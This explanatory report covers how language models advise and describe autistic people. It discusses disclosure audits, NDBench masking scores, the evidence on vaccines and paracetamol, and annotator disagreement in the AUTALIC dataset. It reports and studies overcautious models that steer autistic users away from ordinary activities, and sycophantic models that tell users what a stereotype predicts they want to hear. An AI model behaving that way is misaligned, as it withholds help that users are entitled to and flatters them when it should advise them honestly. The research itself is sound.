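### What autistic people thought of the advice

Wohn, who is autistic, then interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States and showed them examples of how disclosure had changed the models' answers. Some found the cautious advice supportive. Participant 8 did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout", and Participant 5 thought such advice could make them more confident by confirming their own judgement.

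Others found the cautious advice infantilising or restrictive. Participant 9 was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and thought this could do real harm. Participant 11 thought the same advice made some sense. Participant 4 said of the models' caution, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Participant 1 noticed that a model praised other users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in.

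Wohn and colleagues don't report how many of the 11 took each side. A tally would be misleading anyway, because some of them welcomed cautious advice in one situation and found it patronising in another. So a developer can't solve the problem by sorting autistic users into those who want protection and those who want encouragement.

The participants agreed more about style. Several liked the answers that followed disclosure because they were more specific and gave concrete steps, and one described the ordinary answers as "word vomit". But the researchers had picked the examples by hand. A few participants thought it condescending to assume that autistic users need extra help. All but one of the participants who discussed disclosure, including some of the harshest critics, still leaned towards telling a chatbot about their autism if they wanted advice about other people.

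### Agreement with the user

Language models may tell people what they already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Preference tuning can encourage this because judges tend to like answers that agree with them. Wohn and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains some of the disclosure effect. On their account, the models used a stereotype of autistic people to predict what the user would want to hear, and answered accordingly.

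The audit can't confirm this, because caution and flattery would produce the same answer. A model would tell the tired user to stay at home if it treated autistic people as fragile, but also if it predicted that they want permission to stay at home. A better test would have the user say "I'm autistic and I'd love to go, but I'm nervous." A flattering model should then recommend going, while an overcautious one should still recommend staying at home.

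The interviews suggest more directly that what users like may be an unreliable guide. Participants first saw bar charts showing how disclosure changed the advice, and many assumed the reasons for the changes were biased or condescending. After reading a model's explanation, which might mention the autistic person's comfort, some judged the same advice more favourably. Participant 5 admitted jumping to a negative conclusion.

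The explanation may have shown that the advice was reasonable, although a model can give a considerate reason for almost any recommendation. Someone who reads one friendly paragraph about looking after themselves can't tell, as they could from the bar charts, that the model would have told another tired person to go to the party. If a developer trained the model on ratings of single answers, it might learn to explain its caution more warmly while remaining just as cautious.

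Paired prompts avoid this problem by showing how the answers differ. A developer could show autistic judges both answers and ask whether the diagnosis justified the change. This would still measure preference, but the judges would know what they had lost by disclosing the diagnosis.

### Control over what the model knows

Several interview participants preferred to describe relevant traits instead of giving a diagnosis. Someone might say "I find loud places exhausting after work" without mentioning autism. Describing traits can still change the advice, as it did in most of Wohn and colleagues' tests. But the change would then be based on what the user said about themselves, and the model would have less to infer.

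Describing traits without disclosing a diagnosis gives users some privacy. Wohn and colleagues cite earlier research in which autistic people worried that a data leak could reveal their diagnosis and damage their social lives. A model may still infer autism from a list of typical traits, and Wohn and colleagues expect such inferences to become harder to prevent as companies connect chatbots to more sources of personal data.

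When a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, a disclosure in one can affect its advice in another. A man might mention his autism in March while asking about noise-cancelling headphones, then ask in September whether to attend a networking event. If the model still has the earlier message, he may get the cautious answer without realising why. Participant 5 said they might disclose their autism in a temporary chat so that it would not affect later answers.

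Wohn and colleagues recommend five conditions for using a disclosure, which they adapt from research on consent in social media. It should be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and not burdensome. The last two conflict, because a model that asks ten questions about someone's traits before answering is specific but tiresome. One question would often be enough. A model could ask the user with the invitation, "Would you like to go if you weren't tired?"

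Other suggestions, such as an editable menu of traits or a slider between comfort and new opportunities, give users more direct control. Participant 1 proposed asking the same question with and without mentioning the diagnosis and comparing the answers. Anyone can do this now, but it leaves the work of detecting bias to the people affected by that bias, and a single pair of answers may differ by chance.

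### Profiles and explicit instructions

A company that builds a product for neurodivergent users can describe those users in the system prompt. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested whether such a description alone stops a model from encouraging masking, or whether the model also needs explicit instructions. They ran their benchmark, NDBench, on the chat version of GPT-5 and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, both newer than the models in Wohn and colleagues' audit.

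Each model answered 24 prompts under three conditions: no system prompt, a system prompt containing a user profile, and the same profile with four instructions added. The four profiles described users with autism, ADHD, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD, and included how the user liked to communicate. One of the instructions told the model not to advise users to mask or suppress their traits. Two models, three conditions, four profiles and 24 prompts produced 576 answers. Two language models then scored how strongly each answer encouraged masking, from 0 to 4.

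| Model | No system prompt | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone made almost no difference. The instructions reduced the scores by 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for GPT-5. Elsewhere in the paper, Gupta and Buryi give the final scores as 0.29 and 0.40, which would mean that both models' scores fell by nearly half.

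The paper also gives inconsistent figures for agreement between the two judges. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and requires at least 0.67. For masking, alpha is 0.835 in the text and 0.808 in the table. For the quality of emotional validation, it is 0.735 in the text and 0.700 in the table. All four values are above the threshold, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, but it is a reason for caution about the exact numbers.

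The profile did make answers longer, with more headings and far fewer words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". It evidently affected how the models presented advice, but not whether they encouraged masking. A company that checked only whether the answers looked different might wrongly conclude that its system prompt was working.

The researchers told the models not to encourage masking and then measured whether they encouraged it, which makes the improvement under explicit instructions less surprising. The comparison also rests on less evidence than the total of 576 answers suggests. The 192 answers given without a system prompt come from only 48 distinct pairings of question and model, because the four profiles share the same 24 questions in that condition.

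The judges could not agree on whether answers were infantilising, one of the main complaints in Wohn's interviews. Their alpha for that category was −0.70, far worse than chance. Gupta and Buryi still argue that the low scores for infantilising and stereotyping are evidence that models are not broadly patronising. Scores that unreliable can't support a conclusion either way, and no neurodivergent people rated the answers.

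### Users who want help to mask

Some people ask for help with masking. In one NDBench prompt, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" in meetings asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a system prompt, both models gave practical advice on behaving in meetings. With the instructions, both rejected the aim before helping. One wrote, "You don't need to force yourself to act normal", then offered a way to turn the boss's vague request into something the user could observe.

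The second answer may well be better, since the user's real problem is that the boss hasn't explained what they want. But the user asked how to seem normal, and they may have good reasons. Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"*, studied their own long-term use of AI as neurodivergent people and found that they used it partly to conform to other people's expectations. They acknowledge the harms of masking, but also cite research in which people described masking as a way to gain acceptance or even a necessity. Refusing to mask also has risks, since disclosing a disability at work can lead to discrimination.

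Glazko and colleagues are students, professors and technology workers, and they acknowledge that they represent a very small part of the neurodivergent population. Someone with less secure work may have even more reason to hide their traits, and their employer will not become more tolerant if a model withholds help with hiding them.

It matters whether the user or the model first suggests masking. If an autistic user asks how to make friends and the model suggests copying other people's facial expressions, the model has introduced masking and treated it as the obvious solution. If the user asks how to get through a job interview without rocking in the chair, masking is the user's own goal. A good answer would then give the advice, mention briefly that masking for long periods can be draining, and suggest an alternative such as asking for the questions in advance. NDBench's average scores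 combine prompts that ask for help with masking and prompts that don't, so a lower score could mean that a model has stopped pushing people to conform or has stopped helping those who choose to.

The choice is less clear when someone else makes the request. A parent may want a six-year-old to stop flapping her hands at school, but the burden of stopping would fall on the child. A model could reasonably ask whether the flapping hurts anyone before suggesting how to reduce it, and it might help the parent talk to the teacher instead.

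### Autistic people who reject chatbots

Some autistic people would prefer that autism therapy not use chatbots at all. In November 2026 the board of Autistics for Autistics, a Canadian self-advocacy organisation, published *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy*. It describes therapy in which a child as young as three plays with a talking AI toy, or learns from it how to smile, while the therapist watches on monitors in another room. The board believes that companies designed these products to save therapy centres money, and that the products deprive autistic children of the human contact they need most. The board also cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people to kill themselves.

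A4A Ontario, as the organisation calls itself online, cites no studies of the therapy products and gives no evidence for its accusation about the companies' motives. But its main objection doesn't depend on how well the products work. The board writes that "people need people", and a chatbot would still not be a person even if its language were perfectly affirming. The statement also opposes AI friendships, which conflicts with the wishes of autistic adults who find chatbots useful for company or advice.

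An adult can settle that conflict by deciding whether to use a chatbot, but other people make that choice for a three-year-old in therapy, and the price may influence them. Training a model to follow its user's preferences does little to protect her, because the clinic is the customer and she may not be able to say that she would rather have the therapist in the room.

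## Accuracy about autism and support needs

An answer can use the words autistic people prefer and still be wrong, so a developer who trains for respectful wording may worry about losing accuracy. The risk depends on whether the new wording changes a factual claim, a classification or an evaluation. Evidence can confirm or refute factual claims, such as those about how common autism is, what causes it, which conditions accompany it and how long autistic people live. Classifications place autism in a category such as "disorder" or "disability", and whether they are right depends on how people define the category as well as on the facts. Evaluations, such as calling autism a tragedy or a gift, judge how good or bad it is.

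The sentence "About one person in 127 suffers from the devastating disorder of autism" combines an estimate of prevalence, a classification and an evaluation. "About one person in 127 is autistic" keeps only the estimate. Most recommended rewordings are of this kind, but some remove a fact.

| Original | Rewording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Her brother is at risk of autism." | "Her brother is more likely than most children to be autistic." | Evaluation |
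| "Autism is a devastating disorder." | "Autism is a developmental disability." | Evaluation and classification |
| "He has an intellectual disability." | "He learns in his own way." | A fact disappears |
| "She hits her head and has had two concussions." | "She expresses distress physically." | A fact disappears |
| "He can't be left alone in the house." | "He benefits from support." | A fact disappears |

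A model can avoid deficit-based language and still report grim facts about autism. *You must not fool yourself* (Ruttenberg, 2026), an opinion piece about honesty in AI for mental health, cites research showing that up to 68% of autistic people have at least one other psychiatric diagnosis, and puts their risk of suicide at three to six times that of neurotypical people. A model that dropped "up to" and wrote "68% of autistic people have a psychiatric disorder" would present the top of a range as an average. In a 2023 British study, O'Nions and colleagues estimated that people with an autism diagnosis and no intellectual disability lived about six years less than other people. Many older autistic people have no diagnosis, so that figure may not hold for all of them.

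A model can report these numbers without implying that autism is a tragedy, and none of them shows that it is. Leaving them out could harm an autistic man whose mood is getting worse, because both he and a doctor deciding whether to ask him about suicide need to know about the higher risk.

### Where softer wording loses information

An intellectual disability limits a person's reasoning and everyday skills from childhood onwards. Many autistic people don't have one, so the word "autistic" can't convey it. If a hospital's notes describe a patient only as someone who learns in his own way, a nurse may hand him a consent form he cannot understand. The description "He has an intellectual disability and understands short spoken sentences" is not insulting, and the nurse can use it to decide how to explain the form.

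The most alarming details about self-injury are often the most useful. A doctor who reads that a girl has given herself two concussions since March will treat the problem as urgent and look for a source of pain. The doctor might not do so after reading that she "expresses distress physically", because that could also describe a child who stamps her foot.

Applications for services cause a more common difficulty. The forms usually cover what someone cannot do without help, and an agency bases its decision on the answers. Suppose a father asks a chatbot to help him apply for support for his adult daughter. A model trained to emphasise strengths might write that she loves cooking, but the agency needs to know that she can cook only if someone stands beside her, because she doesn't notice when a pan catches fire. Describing her deficits here is not deficit-based in the sense used in this report,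 because the question requires it. The same description would introduce her poorly to a cookery class, where the teacher needs the warning about the pan but should also know that she loves cooking.

### A comparison of models and people on autism myths

Models can also make factual errors that have nothing to do with kindness. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reported that language models endorsed more myths about autism than people did. The researchers gave 178 people living in Spain a questionnaire with 18 myths and 10 facts, two of which were repeats to check consistency. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as agreement. The researchers put the same statements to the versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini available in May 2025.

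The reported error rate was 36.2% for people and averaged 44.8% for the models. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the models at 41.6%, followed by Claude at 44.1% and Gemini at 48.7%. According to the paper, people did better on statements about social and emotional life, such as "autistic people have no empathy", while the models did better on well-known falsehoods, such as "screen use causes autism". Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel think people have an advantage because they can get to know an autistic person, whereas a model has only text. About a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person.

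The headline comparison is unreliable because the 36.2% figure for people doesn't match the paper's results for each statement. On average, about 22% of participants agreed with each myth and about 28% failed to agree with each fact, and no weighted average of the two can reach 36.2%. Participants' average agreement with all 26 distinct statements, true ones included, was about 37%. If the researchers averaged agreement this way by mistake, a model would have looked worse for agreeing with facts. This is only a guess, and the paper doesn't give the models' results for individual statements, which would settle it.

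The scoring may also have favoured people. A participant who chose the middle of the scale counted as not believing a myth, but the researchers recorded each model's response as a percentage of agreement, so a hedged answer could add to the model's error rate. They don't explain how they calculated these percentages. They also used a one-sided significance test, although they write that they had expected the models to do better. Doubling the p-value of 0.0048 to correct for this still leaves it below 0.01, so the test matters less than the mismatch in the averages.

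Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel drew their myths and facts from research on misconceptions, the DSM-5 and Spanish institutional documents. They don't report asking autistic people or outside experts to check the list. Some items are also about classification rather than fact. The list treats "Autism is a mental illness" as a myth, but the DSM-5 is a manual of mental disorders and includes autism, so whether the statement is false depends on what "mental illness" means. "Asperger syndrome is not autism" is false under the DSM-5, but the previous edition listed the two separately.

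Other myths on the list are false only as generalisations. "They do not adapt to changes" is untrue of autistic people as a group, but insistence on sameness is one of the diagnostic criteria. Some of the 35.4% of participants who agreed with the statement might have meant that autistic people often find change hard, which is correct. The questionnaire would be better if every statement included "all", "many" or "some", as a few of the true ones already do.

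The study therefore can't show that models are worse than people. Its findings also seem to conflict with the high accuracy scores that Rakap and colleagues gave chatbots' answers to caregivers in the same month, although agreeing with a bare statement is a different task from explaining something to a caregiver.

### The dispute over "profound autism"

Researchers can easily overlook autistic people who need constant care. In 2021 the Lancet Commission on the future of care and clinical research in autism, an international group that included clinicians, researchers, autistic people and parents, proposed the term "profound autism" for them. The term covers people who cannot be left alone at home, cannot manage their basic daily needs and need an adult available 24 hours a day. The commission expected most of them to have an IQ below 50, very little language, or both. It advised against using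 the term for young children, whose abilities may still change a great deal.

The best argument for the term is that "autism" now covers so many people that those with the highest needs are overlooked. Russell and colleagues (2019) found that about 94% of the autistic participants in studies published by autism journals in 2016 had no intellectual disability. Treatments and services based on such studies may not suit people who do have one. A name for the group helps governments count its members and plan housing for them. It also helps parents explain their situation without first correcting listeners who imagine an autistic person with a professional job.

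Opponents of the term "profound autism" don't deny that these needs exist. The Global Autistic Task Force on Autism Research, which includes organisations run by autistic people, objected to the term in a 2022 reply to the commission. The psychologist Steven Kapp made a longer case in *Profound Concerns about "Profound Autism"* (2023). Opponents worry that the label lowers expectations, so that a school stops teaching a child to communicate, and that people outside the category will lose services because officials decide their autism is mild. The label also combines needs that call for different help. For example, an autistic woman who can't speak but understands everything she hears needs a communication device more than simplified language.

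A US estimate illustrates that last objection. In 2023, CDC researchers reported that 26.7% of autistic eight-year-olds in their records had profound autism. The records did not show who needed care around the clock, so the researchers counted children who had an IQ below 50 or spoke few or no words. A child who types fluently but doesn't speak could count under this definition. The figure therefore doesn't show that about a quarter of autistic children need 24-hour care, but a model could easily make that claim by combining the commission's definition with the CDC's number.

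The two sides still disagree. Frith's 2026 proposal to split the spectrum goes further than the commission did, while many advocates want a description of each person's needs instead of any new category. Both have a point. A ministry planning residential care needs to know how many people will require it, but a new carer needs details that the label "profound autism" doesn't include, such as whether the man she is looking after can swallow solid food.

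The DSM-5 has no diagnosis of profound autism. A model can explain this if asked, and it can use the term with a parent who uses it. In either case, it should then describe what the person needs.

### Double empathy and the evidence for it

Changes in the science sometimes undermine a deficit claim. For decades, many psychologists explained autistic people's social difficulties as a failure to infer what others think and feel. In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton proposed the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other. If Milton is right, it is inaccurate as well as unkind for a model to attribute every misunderstanding to the autistic person.

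Several experiments support the idea that both autistic and non-autistic people contribute to the social difficulties between them. In 2017 Sasson and colleagues showed non-autistic observers short recordings of autistic and non-autistic adults. The observers formed worse impressions of the autistic adults and were less willing to talk to them. When observers read only a transcript of the words, the difference disappeared, so they were reacting to how the autistic adults looked and sounded, not to what they said.

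Crompton and colleagues (2020) tested communication directly by having people pass a story along chains of eight. Each chain was all autistic, all non-autistic or mixed. The autistic chains preserved as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost more. The double empathy account predicts this result, but the study had only 72 participants in nine chains.

In a larger study of 311 people, Crompton and colleagues (2025) did not find the same pattern. The mixed chains passed on as much information as the others, which counts against a mismatch between the two groups, at least on this task. The autistic chains again did as well as the non-autistic ones, so the result also counts against the older deficit claim.

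Livingston, Hargitai and Shah argue in *Psychological Review* that researchers have not defined double empathy clearly enough to test it, and that they use the term for several different things, including first impressions, rapport and accuracy in reading emotions. Evidence about one of these doesn't establish the others. For example, Sasson's observers may have disliked an autistic speaker's manner but still understood the speaker.

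The older theory also has problems. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) reviewed failures to replicate its main findings and argued that many of the tests depend on language skills. However, a 2019 meta-analysis by Velikonja, Fett and Velthorst found that autistic adults scored, on average, well below non-autistic adults on theory-of-mind tests. One can accept Milton's idea without dismissing those scores, because a low average on a laboratory test is compatible with mutual misunderstanding in conversation.

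The experiments on story chains also involved adults who could hear a story and retell it, so they provide no evidence about autistic people who have little language, some of whom have great difficulty communicating with anyone. A model can safely write that autistic and non-autistic people often misread each other, but writing that autistic people have no social difficulties among themselves would go beyond the evidence, however affirming that sounds.

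### Official claims about vaccines and paracetamol

A developer can't always avoid judging evidence by telling a model to follow official sources, because those sources can disagree. In September 2025, President Trump advised pregnant women not to take paracetamol (known in the US as acetaminophen or by the brand name Tylenol) because of a supposed risk of autism. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, was more cautious. *FDA asks doctors to minimize Tylenol in pregnancy* (Neergaard, 2025) reports that the agency acknowledged in a letter to doctors that "a causal relationship has not been established".

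The FDA pointed to two studies that suggested a link between paracetamol and autism but, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tylenol Warning Kicks Off Label Change Drugmaker May Fight*, did not mention a much larger Swedish one. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review, reports that among the nearly 2.5 million children in the Swedish study, 1.42% of those whose mothers had used paracetamol during pregnancy were diagnosed with autism, compared with 1.33% of the rest. When the researchers compared siblings born to the same mother, who share much of their genes and home life, they found no association. The small difference in the whole population therefore probably came from something about the families.

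Sibling comparisons have weaknesses. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences* notes that the Swedish records showed paracetamol use in only about 7.5% of pregnancies, while other studies put it at around 50%. Many of the children recorded as unexposed must have been exposed, which would tend to hide a real effect. Comparing siblings can also remove an effect that works through biology they share.

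Later evidence has mostly been reassuring. Cunningham (2026), in *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again*, describes another sibling study that found no link. A meta-analysis by Oliveira and colleagues did report an 18% increase in the odds of autism, but Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *Comments on*, attribute the result to a single wrongly extracted estimate. Even if the 18% were correct and causal, it would raise a 1.33% chance of autism only to about 1.6%. Dolan (2026), in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*, reports on a review in which the apparent risk shrank once the reviewers excluded weaker studies. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, a US body of high-risk pregnancy specialists, still recommends acetaminophen as the first choice for pain and fever, according to The Highland County Press' *New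 medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*.

The official position on vaccines is further from the evidence. Until November 2025 the CDC told readers that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. In the current version of *Autism and Vaccines*, still online in September 2026, the CDC begins by rejecting that assurance as "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not excluded a link. But the heading underneath still reads "Vaccines do not cause Autism*". The asterisk used to lead to a note explaining that the CDC had kept the heading because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate's health committee. In July 2026 the agency replaced that note with one that begins "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism" and left everything else unchanged (Disability Scoop, *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On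 Autism, Vaccines*, 2026).

The CDC's best argument concerns vaccines other than MMR. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific advisory body, called the evidence on autism and the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link. A model should not claim that researchers have studied every vaccine equally well. But a shortage of studies is not evidence of harm. No study can rule out every effect, however small, so by the CDC's new standard even "drinking milk does not cause autism" would not be an evidence-based claim.

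The CDC acknowledges that expert reviews found strong evidence of no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, but objects that the evidence is only observational. It also notes that autism diagnoses have risen along with the number of infant vaccines since the 1980s. Psychiatrists widened the definition of autism over the same period, which would raise the number of diagnoses regardless of vaccines. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that the agency left a retracted study on the page when it made the July edit.

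Other bodies contradict the CDC. The American Academy of Pediatrics, quoted in Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and concludes that vaccines are not linked to autism. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, told Disability Scoop that researchers know a great deal about the causes of autism and that they are mainly genetic. Some readers may take the CDC's new note to mean only that researchers don't know why a particular child is autistic, which is compatible with her statement.

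In August 2026 Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had by then spent more than a year looking for a cause and produced no evidence against vaccines. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians no longer refer families to the CDC for vaccine advice.

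The CDC remains a useful source for the diagnostic criteria and for counts of diagnosed children, so a blanket rule against it would also be a mistake. A better rule is to ask whether an official body is deciding something or reporting it. A benefits agency decides who qualifies for its payments, so its website is the best authority on that. Official statements about what causes autism deserve only as much weight as the studies behind them, because no agency can decide the answer. When an official claim and the evidence disagree, a model should explain the evidence and mention the official claim, because the user has probably heard it.

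The claim that vaccines cause autism also upsets many autistic people. ASAN, quoted by KFF Health News, called the CDC's new statements "lies". But the reason to call the claim false is that studies contradict it. A model trained to reject claims because they offend autistic people would be right about vaccines but might be wrong about suicide or life expectancy.

### An answer to a parent

Suppose a mother writes that her three-year-old daughter, Leila, has just received an autism diagnosis and doesn't speak yet. The mother took Tylenol for a fever while she was pregnant, and Leila has had all her vaccines. She asks whether either of these caused the autism, and whether Leila will ever live on her own. An accurate and respectful answer might read:

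> It's very unlikely that you caused this. Large studies in several countries have found no link between vaccines and autism. Parents often notice the first signs in a child's second year, soon after several vaccinations, so it's natural to connect the two. The CDC's website now says studies haven't ruled out a link, but it doesn't give good evidence that there is one. Some studies have found slightly more autism among children whose mothers took Tylenol, but the difference disappeared when researchers compared brothers and sisters, so the drug probably wasn't the reason. A high fever can be harmful in pregnancy, and treating yours was sensible. Genes play a large part in autism, though doctors often can't say why a particular child is autistic. It's too early to tell whether Leila will live on her own. Some children who don't speak at three learn to speak later, and others don't. Some autistic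 adults live alone, and some need a person with them all the time. For now, helping her communicate is most useful. You could ask for a hearing test and a speech and language assessment, and ask about pictures or a tablet she can use to tell you what she wants. If she loses skills she already has, or starts to hurt herself, she should see a doctor soon, because she may be ill or in pain. How does she let you know at the moment when she wants something?

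Leila is three, so it is accurate to say that it's too early to tell whether she will be able to live alone. If she were sixteen and had always needed someone with her day and night, "it's too early to tell" would be falsely reassuring. The answer should then be that she will probably need that care as an adult, and it should help her mother find out who will provide it.

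## Who decides what counts as ableist: annotators and benchmarks

A developer who wants to change how a model writes about disability needs labelled examples to train and test the model, but reasonable people disagree about which examples are ableist. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) point out that developers often treat annotators, the people who supply the labels, as interchangeable, although an annotator's social position affects their judgements. Two groups of annotators asked whether an answer sounds pitying may therefore produce different training sets and test results.

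### AUTALIC

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) built *AUTALIC*, which they describe as the first dataset for detecting anti-autistic language in context. They collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit, along with the sentences around them. The context matters. For example, one post states that "autistic people are broken", but the next sentence attributes this view to a charity and rejects it.

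Nine undergraduate researchers in the United States, at least three of them neurodivergent, worked in three groups of three. They labelled each sentence as ableist, not ableist, or in need of more context. By majority vote, they labelled 242 sentences, or about 10%, as ableist.

The majority vote obscures much of the disagreement among annotators. They used the label "ableist" 1,023 times in total, but the 242 sentences that the majority labeled ableist can account for at most 726 of those labels, or three per sentence. At least 297 other sentences must therefore have had one annotator who called them ableist and was outvoted. Rizvi and colleagues published every individual label, so other researchers can study these cases or count the votes differently.

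Annotators disagree most about the wording that matters most for deficit-based framing. Of 100 highly disputed sentences that the researchers examined, 48 used medical terminology or stereotypes. One was "Autism or ADHD or otherwise, you still have to learn basic etiquette." An annotator objected to expecting autistic people to learn neurotypical manners without expecting anything in return, but another reader might take the sentence as ordinary advice.

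AUTALIC consists of labeled text from Reddit, where "aspie" may be an insult from a stranger or a name that an autistic person uses for themselves. A chatbot is never an autistic speaker, so labels that depend on who is speaking don't transfer easily to its answers. They are more relevant to interpreting users' messages. Companies also need the researchers' permission to use the dataset commercially or for automated moderation.

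### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is misleading when most sentences are harmless, because annotators who label almost everything "not ableist" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 sentences and each calls ten of them ableist. They agree that four are ableist and 84 are not, so they agree on 88%. If each had picked ten sentences at random, they would both have said "ableist" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "not ableist" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which gives 82% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

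AUTALIC's annotators had an average score of 0.25 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people. Rizvi and colleagues also had four language models, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, label the same sentences. The models' average kappa with the human labels was 0.091. Gemma 2 and Mistral reached 0.34 with each other, so models can label sentences in similar ways that differ from how people label them.

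### Why small models disagree with people

*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons that people and four small models gave for their labels. The people considered who was speaking and why, while the models mostly reacted to individual words. The models flagged slurs even when the writer was quoting someone to disagree with them, and flagged "aspie" and "autie" even when autistic people were describing themselves.

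Medical wording had the opposite effect. The models did not flag sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness, even when given 58 examples that people had labelled anti-autistic. Asking the models to answer as someone who accepts autistic people also made little difference.

This result may come partly from the prompt, which told the models to explain each decision in under five words, leaving room for little except a keyword. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, later tried longer instructions, some of which told models to work out whether the speaker was autistic before deciding. The models still relied heavily on keywords. One recognised "aspie" as a reclaimed term in the question "Is that an aspie thing that it bothers me this much", but flagged the sentence anyway because it judged that the writer was reinforcing stigma against themselves.

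Across eight models and seven kinds of prompt, only about 17% of the sentences the models flagged were ableist according to the human labels. The models also missed nearly half of the sentences that humans had labeled ableist. A moderator who relied on them would remove many posts by autistic people and leave much of the hostile material up. The largest model had 20 billion parameters, so these results can't show how well the much larger models behind leading chatbots would do.

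### Giving some annotators more weight

Autistic annotators are often a minority, so a majority vote can overrule them on language about autism. In the 2026 study, Rizvi and colleagues proposed giving more weight to annotators who have more autistic traits and less bias against autistic people. Each annotator took three tests:

- The Autism-Spectrum Quotient is a questionnaire about autistic traits, such as noticing small sounds.
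- The Societal Attitudes Toward Autism scale asks, for example, whether autistic people should have children.
- An Implicit Association Test measures how quickly someone pairs autism with pleasant and unpleasant words.

The researchers rescaled each result from 0 to 1, reversed the last one so that a high score meant less bias, and averaged the three into a trust score. An annotator's weight is their trust score divided by the average for their group. Each vote is 1 for ableist or 0 for not ableist, and a sentence is labeled ableist if the weighted average of its votes is above 0.5.

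This example uses the sentence about etiquette, with invented annotators and votes. Ruth has a trust score of 0.80, Owen 0.65 and Carla 0.62, so the group average is 0.69. Their weights are 1.16, 0.94 and 0.90. Ruth calls the sentence ableist and the other two do not.

| Method | Calculation | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 0.33 | Not ableist |
| Weighted vote | (1.16 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 0.39 | Not ableist |
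| Weighted vote if Carla's label is missing | (1.16 + 0) / (1.16 + 0.94) | 0.55 | Ableist |

Ruth loses under both methods when all three vote. She would need a weight above 1.5 to win alone, and the highest in the study was 1.168, so the weights can break a tie but can't overturn a two-to-one majority. They also raise the score from 0.33 to 0.39, which would matter only to a developer who trained a model on the scores instead of the final labels.

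This helps explain why the method changed the results so little. The models' average kappa was 0.012 lower against the weighted labels than against the majority labels, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that majority voting systematically underrepresents autistic and accepting perspectives, but their formula barely corrects for this because the annotators' trust scores were too similar. A developer who wants a minority view to count would need to weight annotators much more unequally or report results separately for each group.

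It's also unclear whether the tests identify better judges. When the researchers weighted annotators only by their stated acceptance of autistic people, the labels became more permissive, because the more accepting annotators called fewer sentences ableist. Weighting only by autistic traits made no significant difference. Most of the added strictness seems to come from the reaction-time test. Each annotator took it only once, although the tests' developers say that repeated sittings give more reliable results.

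The three annotators with high autistic-trait scores agreed with one another only modestly (kappa 0.208). The group with the most bias agreed far less (0.016), but it included one person who gave almost every sentence a label other than "not ableist". A developer could find and exclude that person by looking at their labels, without testing anyone's attitudes.

Autistic annotators are worth listening to with or without this formula, because they are more likely to know how a word such as "aspie" is used among autistic people, and because the language affects them. But a trait score is a crude measure of that knowledge. An autistic person with a high score who has never met another autistic person gets more weight than one with a lower score who has run a support group for years.

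### Instructions that settle the question in advance

Before starting, AUTALIC's annotators attended an orientation that linked the medical model to Nazi eugenics, described the harms of treating autism as a deficit, and presented neurodiversity as the belief that all kinds of mind are valid. One prompt in the 2026 study likewise told models to "view autism as a valid difference in neurotype".

One objection is that this is circular. Annotators who follow such instructions will label a good deal of medical wording ableist, so their labels can't be evidence that the wording *is* ableist. Frith, who defends calling autism a disorder, could reject the labels by rejecting the instructions. If a model labels "autism is a disorder" acceptable, it may have failed to detect offensive wording, or its answer may reflect a different account of autism.

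Some definitions are also very broad. Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*, counted sentences as implicitly anti-autistic if they called autism a disease or focused on "curing" or "diagnosing" it. Taken literally, this definition covers "How do doctors diagnose autism?", which many autistic adults have good reason to ask.

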